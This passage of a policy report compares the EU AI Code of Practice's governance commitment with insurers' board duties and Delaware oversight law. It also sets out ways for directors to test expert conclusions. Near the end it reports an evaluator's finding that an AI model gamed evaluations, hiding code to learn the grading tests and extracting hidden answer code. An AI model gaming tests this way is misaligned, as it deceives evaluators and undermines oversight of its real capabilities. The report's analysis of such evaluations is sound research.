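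The chief executive then decides to launch. The Code prohibits a launch unless the company has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it does not specify who makes that determination or who decides to launch. The board could require its own consent for any model within, say, 15 points of a tier. The company must describe in the Model Report how it decided to launch, including whether independent external evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision. An honest description would make it fairly clear if the board had played no part.

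The report then needs any approvals the company's rules require, in this case the chief executive's signature again. The company gives the AI Office access to the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. It does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before launching the model.

If the company sends only an interim report at launch, the report must include the justification for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The company must finish the assessment before launch, but it can submit the detailed documentation of the tests later. A board that wanted to vote on the launch could therefore have the justification to read while the evidence was still in the evaluators' files.

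Directors still have opportunities to act after the launch. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a better testing method. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. The risk committee might, again on its own initiative, ask for the report's list of conditions that would defeat the justification and check every quarter whether any of them has occurred.

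The Code requires only that someone independent oversee the risk processes, that assurance about them reach the supervisory directors or their substitute, and that the management body oversee resources. Under Measure 10.1, the company must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. This record might include directors' questions if they took part in those decisions. EIOPA expects an insurer to document how its board challenged the assessment, but the Code has no equivalent expectation.

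### How the drafts changed

The Commission published three drafts before the final Code, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The first draft included a commitment to ownership of systemic risk at all levels of the company, including the executive and board levels, according to summaries by two law firms, A&O Shearman (*European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*) and DLA Piper (2024). DLA Piper adds that the company should base any decision to develop or deploy a model on its safety report for that model.

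The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) gave more detail on what directors should receive. It also introduced the term "management body", borrowed from existing EU usage, including the Digital Services Act, to cover different corporate structures. Several of the details were in "potential key performance indicators" attached to the commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed these indicators.

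| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Named supervisory directors, such as a risk or audit committee (indicator) | A committee of supervisory directors, or adherence to a listed standard | A committee of supervisory directors, or one or more independent bodies |
| Information for overseers | At least everything the company documents for the authorities (indicator) | Appropriate access to information and knowledge | Appropriate access to information and knowledge |
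| Review of the Framework | At least every six months, with a report to the supervisory directors | At least every 12 months, sent within five business days to the supervisory directors or another independent body | At least every 12 months, with no express duty to send it to directors |
| Internal audit | Reports directly to the responsible supervisory directors (indicator) | Independent of the executives and in line with professional best practice | "Appropriate" internal assurance |
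| Launch decisions | The Framework describes how decisions go up through the company, including to the management body | No mention of directors in the commitment on proceeding | The Model Report describes how the company made the decision |

The final Code is looser in most of these respects. The most important loss for directors is probably the minimum set by the second draft's indicator, which would have given them access to at least the material that the AI Office could demand. Under the final Code, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, while directors receive whatever the company considers appropriate. Company law often gives directors rights to information, but those rights would not normally extend to an outside council that took the board's place.

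The second draft also required companies to check, six months after launching a model, whether its Model Report followed the Framework and contained enough evidence to judge compliance. Companies had to report the result to the supervisory directors. Many stakeholders, especially AI companies, objected that such assessments would create too much paperwork for too little improvement in safety, and the chairs removed this one from the third draft. The final Code again requires companies to assess, as part of the yearly review, whether they have followed their Frameworks, but it does not require them to report the result to directors.

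According to the chairs, some stakeholders had found the allocation of responsibilities too prescriptive, partly because they read the performance indicators as compulsory, which the chairs had not intended. Others wanted to know which existing standards they could follow. The third draft therefore states an overall goal and describes specific ways of meeting it, without ruling out others. It also makes clear that a council or similar body can take on the supervisory role, so that the commitment fits companies with unusual structures.

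Under the third draft, a company could earn the presumption by adhering to a single listed standard, such as the Three Lines Model or the relevant part of the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The final Code is stricter on this point and requires the company to meet all four conditions. It keeps the ban, introduced in the third draft, on a chief risk officer who runs research or product development.

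The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The final Code includes non-retaliation only as one of the examples in Measure 8.3, though the EU's whistleblower directive still applies.

The governance commitments in the second and third drafts did not require directors to approve each Model Report either. At these stages, the drafters weakened the flow of information to the board, but they did not remove any requirement for the board to approve each report.

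### What a signature means

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risk, whether or not it signs the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

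Companies that sign the Code can expect more predictable supervision. In its invitation to sign, the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for Signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Its enforcement powers include requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute. Since August 2026, when those powers were due to take effect, a Signatory that ignores Commitment 8 has risked enforcement as well as criticism, although the AI Office would presumably still have to connect the failure to the company's duties under the Act.

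A company can sign the Code without a board vote. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign the form, and the European Commission gives a senior executive as an example. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a company can withdraw at any time, but it would then have to prove its compliance with the Act in another way.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's list had 21 Signatories to the full Code on 9 September 2026:

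- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM and LINAGORA
- Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so Commitment 8 applies to it, but it must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

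In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 Signatories to the full Code. By September, eight of these were no longer listed, among them Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures. They probably make little difference to Commitment 8, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and all the large developers on the April list were still listed in September.

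### What the AI Office has said about Commitment 8

The AI Office appears to have published no interpretation of Commitment 8, but it chairs a Signatory Taskforce where one could be discussed. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026) records that the AI Office announced the group on 2 February 2026 to help companies apply the Code consistently. At the group's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, Signatories and the AI Office discussed how to implement specific measures in the safety and copyright chapters, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

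The AI Office may issue guidance at any time, which could settle how independent an "independent body" has to be, whether executives alone can oversee resources under Measure 8.2, and what information the overseers of systemic risk should receive. The Office must also review the Code at least every two years. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. If it led to a stronger role for directors, the new text would bind only the companies that chose to sign again.

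## How the two sets of duties differ in approval, competence and personal liability

In the table below, the articles are from Solvency II, the numbered guidelines from EIOPA, and the measures and Commitment 4 from the AI Code.

| Question | Insurer and its ORSA | AI company and its Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears ultimate responsibility? | The board (Article 40) | The company; the Code shares out tasks without making any one body ultimately responsible |
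| Who approves the method? | The board approves the ORSA policy (Guideline 4) | Whoever the company's own rules name approves the Framework |
| Who approves the result? | The board (Guideline 6) | Whoever the company's own rules name |
| Who should challenge the result? | The board (Guideline 2, which is not legally binding) | Nobody in particular; allowing challenge of decisions is one sign of a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3) |
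| What must directors know? | Enough for their own tasks and, between them, enough to oversee the company (Article 42 and the Delegated Regulation) | The Code sets no standard |
| Must the board do the overseeing? | Yes | No, a council or other suitable independent body may do it (Measure 8.1) |
| How does the assessment affect business decisions? | The company must take it into account in strategic decisions (Article 45) | The company may not launch the model unless it finds the risks acceptable (Commitment 4) |
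| What does a director risk personally? | It depends on national law; in Ireland, sanctions from the Central Bank | No penalty under the Code, but possible claims under company law |

The Code is stricter than Solvency II about business decisions. An insurer that falls short of its own capital limit in the ORSA could still expand, provided it meets the legal requirement and can explain itself to the supervisor. An AI company that finds a model's risks unacceptable can't launch the model. But the company can lift this restriction by finding the risks acceptable, so it matters a good deal who approves that finding.

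### Who approves the conclusion

There is a reasonable case for letting AI companies choose, because some have unusual corporate structures. For example, a non-profit foundation may control the company, or a trust may appoint some of the directors. The best-informed overseers may sit on a council outside the board. A rule written for an ordinary board would fit these companies badly.

AI companies also release models more often than insurers write ORSAs. Suppose a developer launches three models a year and makes five further changes that each require an updated Model Report. If the full board had to approve every report, it would vote eight times a year, sometimes at a few days' notice. Incidents can require even faster action. The Code gives a company two days to send the AI Office an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical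 infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Either event could also oblige the company to update its Model Report, though the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for that.

A specialist council might also be better than a board at reviewing risk reports. A virologist and a security engineer could read the full test results and notice that the evaluators had used an outdated method, while a board of retired chief executives might approve the same results without challenging them.

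These are good reasons to let someone other than the full board examine the evidence, but weaker reasons to leave the approver unspecified. Suppose someone uses a model in an attack that the company's Model Report had treated as very unlikely. The council says that it oversaw the company's processes and that they ran as planned. The head of internal audit checked the same processes. The directors had delegated oversight to the council. The chief executive signed the report, but she relied on the risk team and wanted to launch. The company complied with Commitment 8, yet nobody outside management had to answer for the conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

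The AI Office might not learn in advance who approves a Model Report, because a company's Framework has to explain only how the company confirms updates to the Framework itself. The Model Report describes the decision to proceed, but the model is usually on the market by the time the Office receives the report.

Insurers also face urgency when a sudden change in their risks calls for an extra ORSA. Their boards can meet at short notice or give the work to a committee. The Code could have required each company to name an approving body of its choice that had no part in building the model. A developer could then have chosen three directors who could meet within a day, and kept the full board for models close to a dangerous tier. This would have preserved most of the flexibility and given the AI Office someone to question.

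### Who is competent to approve it

Solvency II requires insurers to notify the supervisor of new directors, but Ireland also requires approval. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Guidance on the Individual Accountability Framework* (2023), directors, the chief risk officer and the head of the actuarial function all hold "pre-approval controlled functions". To seek approval for a new director, the company sends the Central Bank a questionnaire about the candidate and a statement of their proposed responsibilities. The company must also certify that the people in these roles meet the fitness standards. One non-executive, usually the chair of a board or committee, is responsible for directors' induction and training.

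The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for the directors of a model developer, and Article 55, on the developer's duties, sets no standard for what they know. Once the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems apply, Article 26 will require organisations that use such a system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But those people supervise a system in use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and need not have any connection to the developer's board.

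The Code regulates the qualifications of testers more closely than those of directors. If an independent external evaluator took part in the tests, the company must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report by reference to set qualification criteria. The executives who own the risks, and any independent body that takes the board's place, need only be "suitable". The Code does not require even that of a committee of directors. Three directors with no scientific training could oversee a company's biological risk assessments, and the company would still be presumed to have complied with Measure 8.1.

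A fitness test would be harder to run for directors of AI companies than for directors of insurers. A supervisor can check whether someone is a qualified actuary, but AI model testing has no established profession, so a regulator would have to weigh publications and past jobs. Many people with the right experience have also worked for AI developers or own shares in them, so a strict test could leave a company unable to find directors who both understand the evaluations and have no stake in the result.

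The collective standard for insurers would ease this problem. A board could meet it with one member who knew how evaluators test models, another who understood security and a third with public health experience. The rest could be generalists. Even so, a fitness test can establish only that a director is able to follow the discussion, not that she will contribute to it.

### What an Irish insurance director risks

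Article 40 makes an insurer's board responsible as a body, and the consequences for each director depend largely on national law. Ireland's Individual Accountability Framework, based on a 2023 statute, assigns responsibilities to named people. Its central part, the Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR), covers insurers but not, so far, reinsurers or captives (insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks), according to William Fry's *Save the Date SEAR to Apply to INEDs from 1 July 2025*. SEAR first applied to executives. It has applied to non-executive directors since 1 July 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Individual Accountability*.

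Some responsibilities come with a particular role. For instance, a non-executive director oversees and monitors the company's strategy and management, and the chair of the risk committee leads that committee. The company must allocate other responsibilities to people in senior posts. These include implementing the ORSA process, managing internal stress tests and the calculation of capital, and making sure that someone properly validates the technical provisions.

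The company chooses who takes each responsibility, but the Central Bank of Ireland expects it to pick the most senior person in charge of the area. Two people can share a responsibility only if they share a post, and each is then fully accountable for it. Whoever holds a responsibility may delegate tasks but remains responsible for the outcome. Non-executives must hold seven of the general responsibilities, including protecting the independence of the risk function and overseeing the chief risk officer.

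According to McCann FitzGerald's *The Individual Accountability Framework and SEAR* (2026), each person has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent the company from breaking, or continuing to break, financial services law in his or her area. Someone who fails in this duty can face the Central Bank's Administrative Sanctions Procedure, its formal process for penalising breaches. Mondaq's *SEAR Regulations Signed and Other Individual Accountability Framework Developments* reports that the Central Bank made minimal changes to its guidance in April 2024.

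Suppose the imaginary Irish insurer has made its chief risk officer responsible for the ORSA process and the chair of its risk committee responsible for the risk function's independence. The chief executive tells the risk team to keep assuming that the company could borrow €45 million after a storm, although the team no longer believes it. If the company broke the law as a result, the Central Bank could ask the risk officer what she did about the instruction and the committee chair how he protected her team. Either might have a good answer, such as a written objection or an urgent item on the board's agenda. The other non-executives would have less to explain, because the guidance sets their standard as what is reasonable to expect of someone who does not run the business.

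The regime punishes directors only if the company has broken the law, not merely because an ORSA turns out to be wrong. The expectation that the board will challenge the ORSA appears only in a guideline, so a director who says nothing at the meeting has not clearly caused a breach. That director could still breach the separate conduct standards, which require individuals to act with due skill, care and diligence, including as board members. The responsibility for the ORSA concerns implementing the process, so it will often belong to an executive, and no single director has to take responsibility for the board's approval of the result.

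### AI laws that bind the company

The AI Act imposes its duties on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code adds no penalties for individuals, and one of its recitals states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

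California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, their internal governance. Its duties and civil penalties also apply to the company. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for a board committee, but it is voluntary and its signatories are companies. None of these instruments makes a named director answerable for a safety finding, as an Irish insurer's chief risk officer may be for the ORSA process. An AI director's personal exposure therefore comes mainly from general company law, which for many American companies is Delaware law because they are incorporated there.

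### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Delaware's duty of oversight takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's main risks to the board's attention, and must then monitor it. A director who makes no such effort breaches the duty of loyalty. This matters because Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

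The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Stockholders can sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, if they can show reason to doubt that the board would decide impartially. Few *Caremark* claims get past the early stages, and the best-known exception involved an ice cream company.

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas manufacturer, made almost nothing but ice cream. From 2009, inspectors found problems in its plants, including condensation that dripped into open cartons. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can be fatal, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers received these results, but a stockholder who later sued the directors alleged that they were never told. The only sanitation report in the board's 2014 minutes was a manager's remark in September that an outside audit had gone well.

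In February 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had also found listeria in its products. The board met six days later but did not discuss the finding. In late March, after a second recall, the directors passed a resolution in support of management. By 20 April, the company had recalled all its products. Three people died. Blue Bell laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its stockholders.

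In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the company's board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to pass on important safety reports. The directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and received regular government inspections, and that managers often spoke to the board about operations. A lower court dismissed the case, but Chief Justice Strine, writing for a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court, reversed that decision. He reasoned that following the food regulations showed at best that managers were doing something about safety, not that the board had any way of monitoring it.

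The court also examined the independence of one director, W.J. Rankin. He had spent his career at Blue Bell and risen to finance chief under the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. He had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, which the lower court took as a sign of independence. Strine disagreed, because it is much harder to sue a friend than to vote against him. Directors who owe their careers to an AI company's founder could face the same objection.

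Still, the decision only allowed the case to go ahead. The court assumed that the stockholder's factual claims were true, and it did not decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith or assess how well a monitoring system has to work. Strine explains that plaintiffs usually lose when the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors. Courts had dismissed claims against directors of a bank that paid $50 million in fines, of Citigroup after it lost billions on subprime mortgages, and of General Motors after customers died. General Motors had a system for reporting risks to the board, and it was not enough for the plaintiffs to argue that the system should have been better. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) concludes that *Marchand* "does not signal a sea change".

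### Boeing's directors

In the Boeing case, the court applied the same duty to a much more technical product. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty sensor readings had caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no procedure for getting safety reports from management. They also alleged that the board was too concerned with rapid production.

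In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors proceed. She held that the stockholders had adequately alleged a lack of board-level monitoring, and she accepted their argument that the first crash was a warning the directors had ignored. *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) places the decision in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product-safety disaster.

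The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, so the court never decided whether the directors had breached their duty. Their liability insurance paid the settlement, so they did not have to pay it themselves.

Lawyers' practical advice after the case was partly about record-keeping. Delaware stockholders can demand to see a company's books and records before they sue, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can hand over. At Blue Bell, the minutes had been the stockholder's best evidence. EIOPA similarly expects insurers to record how the board challenged the ORSA.

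### What *Marchand* would mean for an AI board

Suppose the imaginary American developer with the new biology-capable model is a Delaware company. If its risk committee receives a summary of the safety evaluations every quarter, a *Caremark* claim would probably fail, even if the directors accepted the evaluators' safety margin without questioning it. Delaware law requires directors to try to stay informed, but not to challenge what they learn, which EIOPA does expect of an insurer's board. Directors would still be taking a risk if they deliberately ignored an obvious warning.

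If the company assigned oversight to an outside council, as the Code allows, and the council never reported to the board, the company could satisfy Measure 8.1 while its directors knew as little about dangerous capabilities as Blue Bell's did about listeria. Going by Strine's answer on food regulation, compliance with the Code would not show that the board had a system of its own. If the council reported regularly to the directors, it would resemble the outside monitors that have helped other boards defeat such claims.

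*Marchand* may also apply less easily to large, diversified companies. Food safety was central to Blue Bell because the company sold one kind of product. Model safety is presumably as central to a company that sells little besides access to its models. But if a company also runs warehouses and a cloud business, its directors could argue that model safety is one risk among many.

Damages in a derivative suit are also limited to the company's own losses, such as fines, lost sales and the cost of a recall. The families of people who died from listeria would have had to bring their own claims against Blue Bell. If an AI model helped someone cause a disaster and nobody could trace it back to the developer, the company might lose very little, and its directors would then owe it very little.

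## How a director can test a technical conclusion: theory and worked examples

A director who cannot redo an actuary's projection or an evaluator's test may still be able to work out whether to believe it. Two theories from economics predict who really makes the decision and how much managers tell the board. A third, from philosophy, explains how a layperson can judge an expert.

### Who really decides

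*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. One of its examples is a board and its management. The board can always overrule management, but it seldom will if management knows much more and the two want roughly the same things.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because a project she chose blindly could be much worse. If neither succeeds, nothing goes ahead. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that directors understand a matter well enough to decide it themselves 20% of the time, and specialists 90% of the time. The directors then make 20% of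 the decisions and the specialists make 72% (90% of the remaining 80%), although the board has signed those too.

Directors could study harder, but in Aghion and Tirole's model a superior studies less when she trusts her subordinate, expects him to be well informed, oversees many people, or has to decide quickly. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. An AI company's directors would be in the same position if they first heard about a Model Report in the week of the launch. The model also suggests a reason to be suspicious of late documents, because a subordinate whose project would not survive scrutiny might submit it late on purpose, though Aghion and Tirole do not work this out formally.

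The rubber-stamping result assumes that the specialists' preferred option never leaves the board worse off than doing nothing. That may be false for a dangerous model or an undercapitalised insurer. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one project is harmful and the subordinate has evidence that others can verify. The uninformed superior can then refuse to approve anything until she sees evidence that rules out the harmful project. A board can do the same, for example by withholding approval until it has the test records and someone outside the team has checked them, since the team's own assurance would not count as verifiable evidence.

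In the model, heavy supervision also makes a subordinate put less effort into finding things out, because he expects his boss to overrule him. A board that second-guessed every finding might therefore end up with worse findings.

### What managers tell a demanding board

A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) shows that, because of these two roles, telling the directors more gets her better advice but also makes it easier for them to interfere. Independent directors monitor her more closely, so she has more reason to withhold information from them.

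In the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005) derive a threshold of independence. The chief executive shares her information with any board below it and with no board above it. To take invented numbers, suppose that better advice is worth €2 million to her and that losing control of a decision would cost her €10 million in influence and reputation. If telling a friendly board raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is €1 million and she talks. If telling a tougher board raises it by 30 points, the expected cost is €3 million and she keeps quiet. (The full model also includes a benefit to her from sharing: if the directors are going to take over the decision anyway, she would rather they knew what they were doing.)

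Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may be better off with a friendly board. This conclusion does not carry over easily to AI risk, because their analysis considers what is best for shareholders, and much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people. The chief executive in their model also controls what the board learns. A company could change that by requiring its evaluators to send their full results straight to the risk committee. The second draft of the AI Code came close to this by setting a minimum for what overseers should receive. Adams and Ferreira warn that making boards more independent is not enough unless directors also get better access to information.

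Adams and Ferreira predict that in two-tier companies the chief executive talks freely to the management board, which only advises her, but informs the supervisory board only if she does not much mind losing control. An outside council under the AI Code could, like a supervisory board, be highly qualified but badly informed. However, Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be difficult to test how much managers share.

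### Judging the expert instead of the evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Many of an expert's statements are "esoteric", meaning that a layperson has no way of checking them. But there are five other kinds of evidence to go on:

- **Argument:** how well each expert defends a view and answers the other's objections
- **Agreement:** how many other experts take the same side
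- **Credentials:** what other experts think of each one's competence, including degrees and professional qualifications
- **Interests:** whether either expert has something to gain from the conclusion
- **Track record:** how often each expert has been right before

A director can use the first of these without following the details. If an outside tester raises five objections to a safety finding and the company's evaluator answers all five, while the tester has no reply to the evaluator's criticisms, the evaluator probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the director is judging the people rather than the model. A director can easily get this wrong, since a well-rehearsed speaker can seem better informed than he is.

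On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. The difference is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid for a study, though it does not prove that the companies' studies were wrong, because companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs.

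Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in a particular city a century from now, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands the method.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute for themselves, but doubts that judging the experts gets them much further. Still, directors have an advantage over Goldman's layperson, who often has to choose between strangers. Directors can question the same specialists every year, demand documents and pay for a second opinion.

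### Which tests weaken when the field is young

Insurance directors can use most of Goldman's tests. Actuaries have their own profession, many of them work outside the company, and directors can compare actuaries' past estimates with actual claims. Four of the five tests are weaker in AI safety, because the field is young and AI companies employ many of the people who know most about their models.

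Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they learned the same methods from the same few teams. If ten evaluators all rely on one test, a flaw in that test can make all ten wrong.

Credentials have a similar weakness. According to Goldman, a qualification shows that established experts were satisfied with a candidate's methods and knowledge, so it is only as reliable as those experts' judgment. AI model testing has no professional examination, and a job at a leading developer is often the nearest substitute.

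A director can use two experts' interests to choose between them only if one has less at stake. Guerrero asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased or have aims of their own. Outside testers are a partial answer, but they often depend on the company for access. In June, for instance, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text first. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions. But it notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

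Evaluators have short track records, and their most important findings are hard to check. If a company reports that a model could not help anyone build a weapon and no attack follows, the evaluators may have been right, or perhaps nobody tried. A board can ask for predictions that it can check within months. For example, before outside researchers start work on a model, the evaluators could write down how much they expect that work to raise its biology score. After four or five models, the directors would know whether the evaluators tend to be too confident.

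Directors can best test a technical conclusion by weighing the arguments for it, provided that they also hear from someone who disagrees. If they hear only from the company's own evaluators, they have nobody to compare them with.

In *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes cognitive islands, fields in which only an expert can recognise another expert. A field is an island if laypeople cannot test for expertise in it, either directly or through a linked field where they do have a test. Some AI testing is clearly not an island, because a tester who claims that a model can break into a computer can demonstrate it on a spare machine. Testing a claim that a model would not try to escape human control is much closer to an island, because a layperson has no comparable demonstration to watch.

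### What a second check adds

Even a board that asks good questions will sometimes block a sound model, so it matters how many sound models it blocks for each bad one it catches. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Of 1,000 new models, 100 are unacceptable. The specialists catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. The board then examines every model the specialists passed, catching 30% of the unacceptable ones and wrongly blocking 5% of the sound ones.

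| | Unacceptable models | Sound models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 |
| Specialists flag | 80 | 90 |
| Specialists pass | 20 | 810 |
| Board then blocks | 6 | 40.5 |
| Go on to launch | 14 | 769.5 |

After the specialists report that a model is acceptable, the chance that it is unacceptable is 20 out of 830, or 2.4%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.02 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

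The board's check lowers this to 14 out of 783.5, or 1.8%. It catches 6 bad models but delays 40.5 sound ones, or 6.75 for each bad model caught. If each delay costs €20 million, the check is worth having when a bad launch does more than €135 million of damage. The damage could easily exceed that if the model could help someone start an epidemic, but probably wouldn't if its worst likely failure is an embarrassing recall.

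The ratio of sound models delayed to bad models caught depends heavily on how common bad models are. If only 1% were bad, the same board would delay about 74 sound models for each bad one it caught. If 30% were bad, it would delay fewer than two. A board should therefore be most demanding about models close to a dangerous tier, where bad ones are presumably more common.

General suspicion doesn't improve the ratio either. If the directors became twice as likely to block everything, they would catch 12 bad models and delay 81 sound ones, which is still 6.75 to one. To improve the ratio, they have to get better at telling bad models from sound ones. If they blocked only 1% of sound models and still caught 30% of the bad ones, the ratio would fall to 1.35 to one.

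### When the board relies on the same specialists

The example assumes that the board can see something the specialists missed, but often the board's only information is the specialists' own slides. If a test failed to reveal a dangerous ability, the slides will be just as reassuring as they would be for a model without it, so the directors will have no more reason to object.

Suppose the board now blocks 5% of each group. It catches 1 of the 20 bad models and delays 40.5 sound ones. Among the models it approves, 19 out of 788.5 are bad, which is still 2.4%. The board's approval is therefore no evidence that a model is sound, even though the board met, asked questions and sent some models back.

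Goldman uses Bayes' rule to prove that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the chance of agreement is the same either way, the second opinion cancels out of the calculation, whether it comes from a blind follower who always agrees or from someone who agrees 80% of the time for reasons unrelated to the truth.

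In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The example here holds whoever is right, because it stipulates that the board is equally likely to object to good and bad models. The dispute does bear on how often real experts who influence one another are that uninformative.

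A board that overlooks this problem can become badly overconfident. If the directors treated their approval as a second, independent test as accurate as the specialists' own, they would put the remaining risk at about 0.5%, less than a quarter of the true figure.

A board can avoid this in two ways, both of which follow from Goldman's account. It can get separate evidence, such as from an outside team that runs its own tests. It can also, without running any tests, examine the specialists' reasons and look for an objection they have not considered. The director of the imaginary Irish insurer did this when she asked who would lend to the company after a storm. She used only the risk team's draft and some knowledge of how lenders behave.

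### Finding the assumption that reverses the answer

One of the most useful things a director can do with a specialist's report is to look for an assumption that, if changed, would reverse the conclusion. The director only needs to know at what value the conclusion changes and whether the evidence rules that value out, not what the correct value is.

Take an insurer that needs €100 million to cover storm claims and another €100 million to cover investment losses. It holds €170 million. The two needs add up to €200 million, but the worst storm and the worst fall in the markets are unlikely to come in the same year. A common formula therefore combines the two risks using their correlation, *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together:

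capital needed = √(100² + 100² + 2 × *r* × 100 × 100)

With a correlation of 0.25, the insurer needs €158 million and has €12 million to spare. With a correlation of 0.75, it needs €187 million and is €17 million short. The shortfall begins at a correlation of about 0.45.

A director can now ask how the team arrived at 0.25 and whether 0.45 is plausible. If the estimate comes from twenty calm years, it may be a poor guide to a year in which a huge storm forces insurers to sell their bonds at the same time. Unless the team has good evidence that the correlation stays low even then, the board should treat the €12 million surplus as an assumption rather than a finding.

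METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a real example from AI. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that relates that time to the model's chance of success.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate of the model's ability therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts. The last column compares each estimate with a hypothetical limit of 40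 hours, which does not come from METR or OpenAI.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Not at all (discarded) | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Far above |

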